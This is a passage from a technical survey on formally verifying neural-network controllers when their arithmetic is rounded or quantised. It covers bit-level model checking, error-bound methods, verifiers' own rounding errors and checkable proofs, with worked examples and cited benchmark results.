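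Simplification removes some of these operations. With subtraction, 15x is 16x − x, which takes one operation instead of three. Weights of zero need no adders, and neurons that multiply the same input by similar weights can share them. A paper by Fiege and Lange in the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) shows that finding the smallest such circuit is NP-complete.

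One step therefore takes very roughly half a million full adders. That is 3.5 million AND gates or, at Brain's 14 clauses per bit of addition, 7 million clauses for each copy of the step in a query. The four 16-bit state variables take only 64 latches.

SAT solvers can often handle formulas of this size, but long sums are difficult for them. When Giacobbe and colleagues added a neuron's products one after another, the solver Boolector timed out on every benchmark. It solved most of them when they instead repeatedly split each sum into equal halves. Both methods always give the same result, so the difference comes entirely from how the solver searches.

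### The one-variable loop on a grid

If the device runs exactly this integer arithmetic, the circuit matches the controller bit for bit, and there is no rounding error to bound. This exactness doesn't extend to the plant, because its state isn't restricted to a grid of values.

We represent the state of the one-variable loop as an integer X, in units of 1/256. The loop doubles X if it is at most 85 and replaces it with 256 − X if it is 86 or more. Init runs from 0 to 128 and Safe from −128 to 256. We assume the words are wide enough to avoid overflow. The loop agrees exactly with the original on these integers because whole-number weights cause no rounding.

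Over the reals, k-induction failed for every k because a run could start at an arbitrarily small negative number. Now the longest run of this kind is

−1, −2, −4, −8, −16, −32, −64, −128, −256

with eight safe states before the unsafe one. It can't start any earlier. Half of −1 is not an integer, and the only other state that leads to −1 is 257, which is unsafe. So k-induction succeeds at k = 9. With f fractional bits it succeeds at k = f + 1, so a finer grid needs a longer unrolling, and at 16 fractional bits k is 17.

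IC3 also finishes. If it blocks exact preimages, its lower bound on x rises through −64, −32, −16, −8, −4, −2 and −1 to 0, which completes the proof. It can be much faster on bits, because the missing lemma, x ≥ 0, means that the sign bit is 0. IC3 can find this lemma from a single counterexample by dropping all the other bits from the blocked state.

The k-induction proof depends on the grid. If Init contained every real number from −1/1024 to 1/2, the integers in Init would still be 0 to 128, so the same proof would succeed. But the real loop would be unsafe, because it doubles −1/1024 to −1/2 in nine steps and leaves Safe at the tenth. IC3's invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, is easier to test because it also makes sense over the reals, where the check that it contains the larger Init fails at once.

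### Adding the error back

To make the model sound, let each integer X stand for all real states from X/256 up to, but not including, (X + 1)/256. If the sensor rounds down, the controller receives X and calculates its output U from that. But the plant doubles the true state, including the fraction that the sensor dropped, so the next integer can be one higher than the circuit predicts:

X′ = 2X + U + e, where e is 0 or 1

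The model checker may choose e freely at every step. Every run of the real plant with this controller now has a matching integer run, so the model is an over-approximation, and a safety proof for it also holds for states off the grid. Safe must end at 255 because 256 now also represents states above 1. The set 0 ≤ X ≤ 255 is an inductive invariant, so the loop is safe.

The disturbance e creates a new problem for k-induction. When e = 1, the state −1 maps to itself, so a run can stay there for any number of steps before it leaves Safe. Requiring all states in a run to differ had no effect on the loop without disturbances, but here it excludes these runs, and k = 9 works again.

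The direction of rounding also matters. If the sensor rounded to the nearest integer, X = 0 would also represent slightly negative states, and e could be −1. The model would then allow the run 0, −1, −3, −7 and so on, which reaches the unsafe value −255 after eight steps. No real run from Init does this, so the violation would be a false alarm, and using more bits would only delay it.

In most plants, e must also cover the rounding of the coefficients. For example, the drug decays by a factor of e^(−0.1) = 0.904837... in each period. The nearest multiple of 1/256 is 232/256 = 0.90625, which is off by 0.0014. At a concentration of 10, this makes the next state wrong by 0.014, or almost four grid units. Extra fractional bits reduce this error but enlarge the circuit. They don't reduce the error of Euler's method, which e must cover separately. Nonlinear plants also need the larger multipliers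 for two variables.

*Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) does this for linear plants and linear controllers. It gives the plant model at least as many bits as the controller, treats the controller's rounding as noise that can take any value within its bounds, and uses interval arithmetic for the plant's coefficients. The earlier *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) also treats rounding in the plant's coefficients as uncertainty about the plant.

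Abate and colleagues also prove safety for all time. One version of their tool unrolls the loop up to a completeness threshold, the number of steps after which a run that has stayed within the limits can never cross them. A second version covers all steps at once with an over-approximation, and its median running time was a seventh of the first's. Both versions search for a controller and check it, and most searches took less than 18 seconds. But these controllers only multiply the state by a few constants, a much smaller calculation than running a neural network.

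### Bit-exact checks of quantised networks

Most experiments with bit-exact neural networks leave out the plant. They check whether a property holds for every input in some range, so they are comparable to a model checker's one-step queries.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested whether bit-exactness matters in practice. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits with 890 neurons, of which 784 are just the pixels of the image. For 244 images they checked whether tiny changes to the pixels could change the answer. Reluplex checked the network over the reals, and Boolector checked versions with 6 to 10 bits. The table shows how often the verdict over the reals was wrong for the quantised network:

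| Bits | Wrongly called robust | Wrongly called vulnerable | Median time, bit-exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

Reluplex took almost no time on most images. The bit-exact check is fastest at low bit widths, which is also where it is most needed. Even at 10 bits, a fifth of the attacks Reluplex found on vulnerable images didn't work on the quantised network.

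More bits don't always make a network more robust on a given image. The 9-bit network classified one altered image as a 5, the 8-bit network as a 0, and the 7-bit network as a 5 again. In the published version of the paper, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) conclude that neither robustness nor its absence is monotonic in the number of bits. The share of robust images still rose from 70% at 6 bits to 91% at 9. So one can expect a network with more bits to be more robust overall, but a proof of robustness at 8 bits doesn't guarantee robustness at 9.

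The same paper contains the experiment closest to a control loop. Its controller balances a pole on a cart and has 4 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and one output. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it for 8 bits and then converted it to other bit widths. In simulation, the 8-, 9- and 10-bit versions reached the top score of 1,000, while the 7-bit version scored 68 and the 6-bit version 17.5. The solver then searched for the largest difference between the outputs of two versions. For starting positions of the pole, the 8-bit and 9-bit controllers differed by up to 0.1, so adding a bit changed the controller's output slightly even though the score stayed the same.

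For the wider range of states that occur during a run, several of these comparisons hit the 24-hour limit, including every comparison with the 10-bit version. This is discouraging because the controller needs only 656 multiplications, about a seventh as many as the network in the size estimate. But comparing two networks is probably harder than checking one against fixed limits. The formula contained no equations of motion, so these results don't show whether the pole stays up.

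Henzinger and colleagues, whose hardness theorem for quantised networks relies on unrealistically wide words, also made such queries faster by shrinking the bit-vector formula. They keep that formula because, they point out, a quantised neuron's output is a staircase with a very large number of flat steps, which makes methods based on linear pieces extremely inefficient. To shrink it, they first bound each neuron's value and fix the variables that the bounds already determine. They then give every remaining variable only as many bits as it needs and remove repeated calculations, which are common at low precision because a 6-bit weight has only 64 possible values. Together, these changes made verification up to a thousand times faster.

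*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) converts the network to C code and checks it with ESBMC, a software model checker. It also bounds each neuron in advance and replaces smooth activation functions with lookup tables accurate to within 0.002. Such a table is exact if the device uses the same one. Otherwise, the model has to include the table's error as another disturbance. Song and colleagues found that longer words increased the running time only below 16 bits, and only for some properties. They also report that QNNVerifier was faster than Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks.

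A larger test of software verifiers was much less encouraging. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, a verifier gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They might do better on an 8-bit controller, because the code in this test uses floating-point arithmetic, which needs more complicated circuits than integer arithmetic.

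### How hardware model checkers perform

Bit-level checkers do well on ordinary hardware designs. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for 330 designs that the organisers ran both in word-level BTOR2 and, after translation, as AIGER circuits. The organisers had removed the problems that every tool solved within ten seconds. With 16 processor cores and one hour per design, the winner, rIC3, solved 274 of the circuits and 267 of the word-level versions. A 2020 version of ABC's Super-Prove, which ran outside the ranking, solved 255 circuits. Expanding the designs into gates evidently did little harm, although a tool in the word-level track may also bit-blast internally.

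Another advantage of the bit-level track is that tools must supply a certificate when they declare a design safe, and a separate program checks it. The checker found 9 of the 992 certificates in the bit-level tracks incorrect. Super-Prove supplied none for its 167 safety proofs. For a safety-critical controller, an independent check may matter more than a few extra solved problems, especially since network verifiers also make mistakes.

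Two papers test hardware checkers on small designs with counters and other word-level arithmetic. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, used 194 liveness tasks. Within five hours per task, ABC solved 57 and nuXmv 117. Their own method solved 180 by training a small network whose output must fall whenever progress is due, then checking that single-step condition with a solver. A follow-up by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, adds safety:

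| Property | Tasks | ABC | nuXmv | rIC3 | Neural certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 206 | 206 | 196 | 190 |
| Liveness | 219 | 78 | 180 | 110 | 192 |
| Both combined | 209 | 96 | 154 | 129 | 172 |

The 2024 paper attributes the failures to arithmetic, where the repeated symbolic calculations of ordinary checkers become a bottleneck. The later results suggest that this is only part of the reason, since ABC and nuXmv solved every pure safety task on the same kind of design, most in less than a second. Unbounded safety of a neural loop belongs in the first row of the table, but these designs mostly count and compare, while a network multiplies by thousands of constants.

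*Neural Model Checking* gives more evidence of how long solvers take on bit-vector queries that contain a network. Its certificates are networks that by default have hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons, in fixed-point arithmetic. On 97% of the tasks, checking the certificate still took longer than training it, and the paper lists long solver times among the method's main limitations.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from running a bit-level hardware checker on a complete neural control loop. *FANNet* (2019) uses nuXmv to study how much input noise a network tolerates, but it doesn't model a plant. The closest test is the unsuccessful one by Vinzent and colleagues, which gave nuXmv the networks as arithmetic constraints rather than as circuits.

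The 8-bit pole-balancing controller would be a sensible first test. By the same rough count as before, its 656 multiplications and their sums need about 30,000 full adders per step, compared with half a million for the larger network. The plant would add a few multiplications of two variables, tables for the sine and cosine, and an error term wide enough to cover the rounding and the motion between samples.

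## From a proof over the reals to the controller that runs

A proof over the reals treats the controller as a mathematical function, but the onboard processor computes a rounded version of it. Bit-blasting includes the rounding in the model. Rounding can sometimes make the control loop unsafe, so a real-valued proof needs a separate argument that it doesn't.

### One error at zero

Suppose the one-variable loop is at x = 0 and the plant receives a control value of −1/256 instead of 0. The next state is −1/256. Even with no further errors, the state then doubles at each step and reaches −1, which is outside Safe, nine steps after x = 0. Higher precision only delays this. With an error of −2⁻⁵⁰, it takes 51 steps, or about five seconds at ten control actions per second.

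In this small network, such an error would have to come from the actuator, because a neuron that is off outputs exactly 0. But a trained network's output is usually a sum of many positive and negative terms, and rounding often leaves a small remainder where the exact terms would cancel.

Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). Over the reals, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.0000029 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994. The k-induction proofs that replace thousands of steps with one simulated run require a monotone loop, so they would not be valid for a controller that behaved this way.

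### Leaving room for errors

A second neuron repairs the one-variable loop:

u = −ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(−2x)

The new neuron is off for x ≥ 0. For negative x it outputs −2x, which cancels the doubling, so the next state is 0. Now let every control value be wrong by up to ε, in either direction and differently at each step. If ε is at most 1/3, the interval −ε ≤ x ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant:

- From a negative state, the exact next state is 0, so the actual one lies between −ε and ε.
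- From a state between 0 and 1, the exact next state lies between 0 and 2/3, so the actual one lies between −ε and 2/3 + ε, which is at most 1.

The interval contains Init and lies inside Safe, so the loop is safe for all time. A larger error could make the loop unsafe, because x = 1/3 is in Init and its successor could then exceed 1.

Choosing a word length is now a separate and much easier problem. Suppose the sensor rounds x down to a multiple of 1/16. The network's output changes at most three times as fast as its input, so rounding changes u by less than 3/16, well below the 1/3 that the proof allows. The weights and biases are whole numbers, so nothing else needs rounding, and four fractional bits are enough. With three, the bound would be 3/8, which is too large.

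The safety proof doesn't include the word length or the rounding rule. If the engineers switch to another processor, they only have to calculate a new error bound, whereas they would have to redo a bit-level proof from the start.

### A game against the errors

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) turns this idea into a general method by extending VerSAILLE, which checks that a network chooses only actions that a proof about the plant permits. The extended method proves safety over the reals under a bounded error and then generates fixed-point code whose error stays below the bound.

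The title refers to a game in which Angel controls the errors and any uncertainty in the plant, and Demon controls the actions. In each round, Angel distorts the sensor reading, Demon picks a permitted action, Angel distorts that action, and the plant moves. Demon wins if the system stays safe forever.

Their example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, with v at least 0 and Tv at most p. Over the reals it never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and the smallest error towards the wall causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the robot can't move back. Repeated small errors use up whatever distance it has left, and Demon loses.

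If the robot can also reverse, Demon wins by aiming slightly away from the wall. With a top speed of V in both directions and errors of up to δ, v must be between −V + δ and −δ at p = 0, so that the robot neither moves toward the wall nor exceeds its top speed. Such a v exists if δ is at most V/2.

The method therefore makes two checks. One concerns only the specification: in every state of the invariant and for every sensor error, some action must remain permitted whatever error Angel adds to it. The other concerns the network:

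Inv(x) ∧ |s| ≤ σ ∧ u = f(x + s) ∧ |e| ≤ δ ⇒ Permitted(x, u + e)

Here s is the sensor error, and e combines the rounding in the network with the inaccuracy of the actuator. If the specification leaves no room for errors, no network can pass, so the first check shows whether to repair the specification or retrain the network. The first check can also raise a false alarm, because it may fail in a state that no run reaches.

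In the one-variable loop, Demon has a winning strategy, which is to choose u = 1/4 − 2x. This aims for the middle of Safe and tolerates errors of up to 3/4. The original controller still loses because it does nothing about negative states. With the second neuron it wins, but only against errors of up to 1/3.

For the robot, Teuber and colleagues use the formula v = M − 100/(p + 10) in place of a network. With M = 10 the formula is safe over the reals, but it gives a speed of exactly 0 at the wall. With M = 9.5 the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5, and for T = 1 they prove this version safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor reading and the speed. An ordinary 32-bit implementation is off by at most 0.0000054, far less than the proof allows. They then used Daisy, a tool that calculates worst-case rounding errors and reduces the number of bits in individual variables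 as far as the error bound allows. The resulting version uses at most 17 bits per variable and cuts the computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

### A brake that had to be perfect

The cruise control specification from VerSAILLE failed the first check. It accepts any state in which full braking just avoids a crash. For example, with a gap of 3.125 and an approach speed of 25, braking at the maximum of 100 stops the approach exactly when the gap reaches 0. Braking at 99 leads to a collision at a speed of 2.5.

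Teuber and colleagues revised the specification and used KeYmaera X to prove the new version safe and robust. (One possible repair is to calculate the braking distance with a deceleration of 99 instead of 100, which changes the condition v² ≤ 200p to v² ≤ 198p.) The network that had passed the old specification also passed the new one, with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration, or 1% of full braking.

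They also tested a cruise control network with only three actions, and the two aircraft networks that had passed VerSAILLE's check:

| Network | ReLUs | Check without errors | Check with errors | Uniform word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 bits |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 bits |
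| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 bits |

The largest increase, from 2 minutes to 9, is probably due to the revised specification, whose more complicated logic leads to more queries. The other increases are modest. Generating the code took between 1.5 and 2 hours per network.

A network that picks from a list of actions needs a different argument. It scores every action and takes the highest, so near a tie even a tiny error can make it choose a different action. If each score can be off by 0.01, any action within 0.02 of the top score might be chosen, and the proof has to show that all such actions are permitted in that state. The three-action network passed this test.

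The word lengths look excessive, since a tolerance of 1% should not need 32 bits. Shortening individual variables saved only 2% to 6% of the total. Daisy must bound the worst-case error of every operation, and these bounds grow from layer to layer, so most of the bits probably protect against an accumulation of errors that would never occur in practice.

An error bound also assumes that no number overflows. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, trained a small image classifier with arithmetic that wraps around, at word lengths from 6 to 16 bits. More than 11% of its internal values overflowed, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. To rule out overflow, a code generator needs the range of the controller's inputs, and a bounded invariant gives that range for as long as the system runs.

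### The same method for a limited time

*Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) combines error bounds with reachability analysis instead of an invariant. Its tool, Nexus, adds a fixed error to the network's output at every step of the analysis. If all the computed sets are safe, Nexus passes the range of each state variable over those sets, along with the error bound, to a code generator called Aster.

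The Nexus evaluation used 12 loops from the yearly competition. Seven were safe with an error of 0.001, and an eighth, a car climbing a hill, was safe with an error of 0.00001. Analysis and code generation together took at most 66 seconds per loop, compared with hours for the networks in the table, though most of the Nexus networks were much smaller.

Aster did not find code for every safe loop. For a cruise control network with seven hidden layers, it found none within 32 bits at either error bound. For one with five layers, it failed at the looser bound of 0.001 but succeeded at the tighter bound of 0.00001. Code that meets the tighter bound also meets the looser one, so suitable code existed even though the first search missed it. The two runs used different settings, and the one with the looser bound started with fewer fractional bits.

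The guarantee holds only up to the time limit, which for the inverted pendulum is one second, or 20 steps. The ranges that rule out overflow also hold only until then, so the proof does not rule out a number wrapping around after the last step.

### How often rounding matters

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the effect of rounding on ordinary image classifiers. The certifier approves an image if the top score leads every other score by more than the lead can shrink within a given distance of that image. It calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

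Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances, from 0.14 to 0.3, Murray searched ordinary test images and found none. When Murray altered the weights so that very large values cancelled out in the last layer, the networks stayed almost as accurate, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of their certificates at the usual distances were false.

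So rounding is mostly harmless for naturally trained classifiers, but this is less reassuring for controllers. Unlike a classifier's error, which affects one answer, a controller's error becomes part of the next state, and the plant may magnify it, as happens in the one-variable loop.

Murray's remedy has the same structure as the method for controllers. It keeps the check over the reals, separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores, and requires the winning score to lead by enough to pass the check and absorb the rounding error. At 32-bit precision, this kept at least 98% of the certified and correctly classified images for four of five networks, and 77% for the fifth.

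### Rounding inside the verifier

Verifiers also run on processors, so they too can make rounding errors. Suppose a verifier using 32-bit floating point has to prove that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is at most 0.5. Just above 2²⁴ the available numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and the result is 0. The true value is 1, so the verifier accepts a false claim. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, presented efficient ways to find inputs that contradict a verifier's result, and found such inputs for two verifiers.

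The case studies by Teuber and colleagues have this weakness. They account for rounding in the controller but check the networks with nnenum, which Murray lists among the verifiers that also assume real arithmetic for their own calculations.

The usual remedy is outward rounding, which iSAT3 also uses. In the example, 2²⁴ + 1 lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so the result lies between 0 and 2. This range contains the true value, so the false claim no longer passes, but the true claim that the result is at most 1 doesn't pass either.

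This loss of precision adds up in a large network. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for the rounding in every operation. At 32 bits, it kept between 1% and 70% of its results for four out of five networks, even in a version that underestimates the rounding, but it lost no results at 64 bits.

Invariants with some slack tolerate this better. In the repaired one-variable loop with errors of up to 1/4, every state satisfying the invariant −1/3 ≤ x ≤ 1 leads to a next state between −1/4 and 11/12. The verifier's bounds could therefore be off by 1/12 at either end without affecting the conclusion. The original invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, has no slack at its lower end.

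Outward rounding gives an interval that contains the exact result, but the deployed network's result may fall outside it. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ involves no rounding, so the interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A processor that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 instead gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

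Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that outward rounding covers a deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the network, but that it may not otherwise. They also built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. Every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of these networks. In slides about a joint project with the car supplier Continental (2026), the same group describes two new verifiers that account for the order of operations.

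Controllers are an easier case than large image networks on graphics processors, because a small embedded processor can perform the same operations in the same order every time. In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't matter if nothing overflows and the rounding comes after the sum.

Z3 uses exact fractions, which avoid rounding in the verifier but are slow. One part of the certifier that Murray tested was too slow for large networks, so Murray replaced it with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its rounding error. The replacement was orders of magnitude faster.

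### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also use fast, imprecise arithmetic, as long as it produces a proof that a simpler program can check exactly. Marabou's certificates are such proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes them as trees that repeat the verifier's case splits, with a separate list of multipliers at each leaf.

To prove that x′ never exceeds 2/3 in the original one-variable loop, the tree needs one split:

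- **Neuron off:** x ≤ 1/3 and x′ = 2x. Multiplying the inequality by 2 gives x′ ≤ 2/3.
- **Neuron on:** x ≥ 1/3 and x′ = 1 − x. Multiplying the inequality by −1 and adding 1 gives x′ ≤ 2/3.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover all possibilities and does the arithmetic, without any search. If its arithmetic is exact, errors in the multipliers can't make it accept a false bound. For example, the earlier proof without a split used the multipliers 2/3 and 1/3. If a verifier rounded them to 0.6667 and 0.3333, they would prove only that x′ ≤ 0.6667. An exact checker would reject this as a proof of x′ ≤ 2/3 but accept it as a proof of x′ ≤ 1, the bound the invariant requires.

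Marabou's built-in checker doesn't meet this standard because it uses floating-point arithmetic itself (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a replacement, the first checker for network verification that has itself been proved correct. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

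Proof checking does catch errors. *PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that learns from its own proofs and writes them in a format that an independent checker, Carcara, can read. Carcara rejected the proofs for two queries that PICID had answered "unsatisfiable". In another case, PICID gave that answer although Marabou had found a counterexample, and the proof had gaps in the parts of the search that PICID had solved incorrectly. Writing proofs for Carcara instead of in Marabou's own format made "unsatisfiable" queries take 1.2 to 1.6 times as long.

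Proof size is a bigger obstacle. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proof tree grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. They propose proving the property for a smaller network that over-approximates the original, and separately proving that the over-approximation holds. They had not yet implemented the idea.

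Bit-level methods have an advantage here, because SAT solvers have produced checkable proofs for years. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) applies this approach to binarised networks, whose values are quantised all the way down to single bits. The method gave certified answers for 99% of the "unsatisfiable" queries in its benchmark. Controllers with 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic lead to much larger formulas and probably much longer proofs.
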